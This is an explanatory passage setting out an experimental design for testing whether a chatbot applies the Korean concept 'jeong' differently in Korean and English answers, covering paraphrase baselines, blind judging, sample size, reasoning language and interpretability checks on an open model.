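Suppose someone reports that a chatbot, asked how to turn down an old neighbour who wants to borrow money, draws on *jeong* in Korean but not in English. The Korean answer advises bringing the neighbour some food the following week, so that the refusal does not end the attachment, while the English one just explains how to say no politely. Researchers could test the claim like this:

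1. Write 40 such situations, half of them in Korean and half in English, and decide in advance what counts as using the idea. Here it might be any advice meant to keep the attachment going after the refusal.
2. Have two translators work independently on each situation and two others translate the results back without seeing the original. Repair or drop every situation that comes back changed.
3. Ask each question in Korean, in plain English and in several English paraphrases, one of which says that the neighbours live in Seoul. Add Korean paraphrases too.
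4. Ask it again in English with an explanation of *jeong* that contains no advice about neighbours or loans.
5. Start a new chat every time, with the same model version and settings and no stored memories, and collect at least 20 answers per version.
6. Have bilingual judges mark each answer without knowing which prompt produced it.
7. Record the language in which the model reasons.
8. Repeat the test on an open model, find the representation that goes with the idea, and change it.

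The variation among the English paraphrases shows how large a difference between languages has to be before it means anything. If the idea appears in 60% of the Korean answers and 30% of the plain English ones, but the English paraphrases range from 15% to 55%, then switching to Korean has little effect beyond that of rewording the English. The number of answers matters too. In a single situation with 20 answers per language, those percentages would be 12 answers against 6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. A consistent gap of that size over 40 situations would be hard to dismiss.

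The explained prompt is like the earlier comparison between a gap word and its definition, but applied to the whole answer. It could make the English answers look better than they are, because a model can repeat an explanation without using it. Judges should therefore credit only advice that applies the idea to the neighbour, such as the advice about food, and not a sentence about how closeness grows over the years.

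Blinding the judges takes some work because they can see which answers are in Korean. One solution is to translate the Korean answers into English, and the English answers into Korean and back, so that every answer has been translated. A second group of judges should read all the answers in Korean. If they find the idea in answers where the first group missed it, the translation into English lost it, and a translator can try again with more words.

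Researchers need to record which language a model reasons in, because models often reason in English even when the prompt is in another language. Models did this with the translated prompts in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which had them score the histories of several countries. If a chatbot works out in English that the neighbour should get some food and then says so in Korean, the report is evidence against the claim it was meant to support. A provider may hide the reasoning or show only a summary, which is another reason to repeat the test on an open model.

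Researchers also need the open model because they cannot distinguish all three hypotheses about how models store concepts from answers alone. An English explanation might lead to the right advice by activating the same representation as the Korean question, or through a different process that produces the same advice. To find out, researchers can copy the representation from a Korean run into a plain English one and see whether the food appears in the answer. As a control, they should copy a representation from a Korean run about something else, in case Korean in general has that effect. They can also delete the representation and see which answers get worse.

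| Hypothesis | Results in the answers | Results inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | The idea appears in Korean and much less in English, even with the explanation; everyday ideas show a similar gap | Korean and explained English prompts activate different representations; deleting the Korean one harms only the Korean answers |
| Shared but English-shaped | Plain Korean prompts lead to advice based on the nearest English idea, such as affection; an explanation improves on them | *Jeong* activates the representation of affection and little that is more specific |
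| Shared and wider than English | English with the explanation does about as well as Korean | Both activate the same specific representation; copying it into a plain English run produces the idea, and deleting it harms both |

If the Korean answers differ from the English ones no more than English paraphrases differ from one another, the original report was probably due to chance or wording. If the explanation fails for *jeong* but similar explanations work for everyday ideas, the model may have mostly the same concepts in both languages plus some specific to Korean, or the explanation may be poor.

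Few people who post a screenshot will test it this thoroughly, but they can do a rough check in an afternoon. They can ask the question ten times in each language, using a new chat each time, and try three English rewordings, including one that says the neighbours live in Seoul. If any English version regularly produces the same advice as the Korean one, the model did not need Korean to give it.
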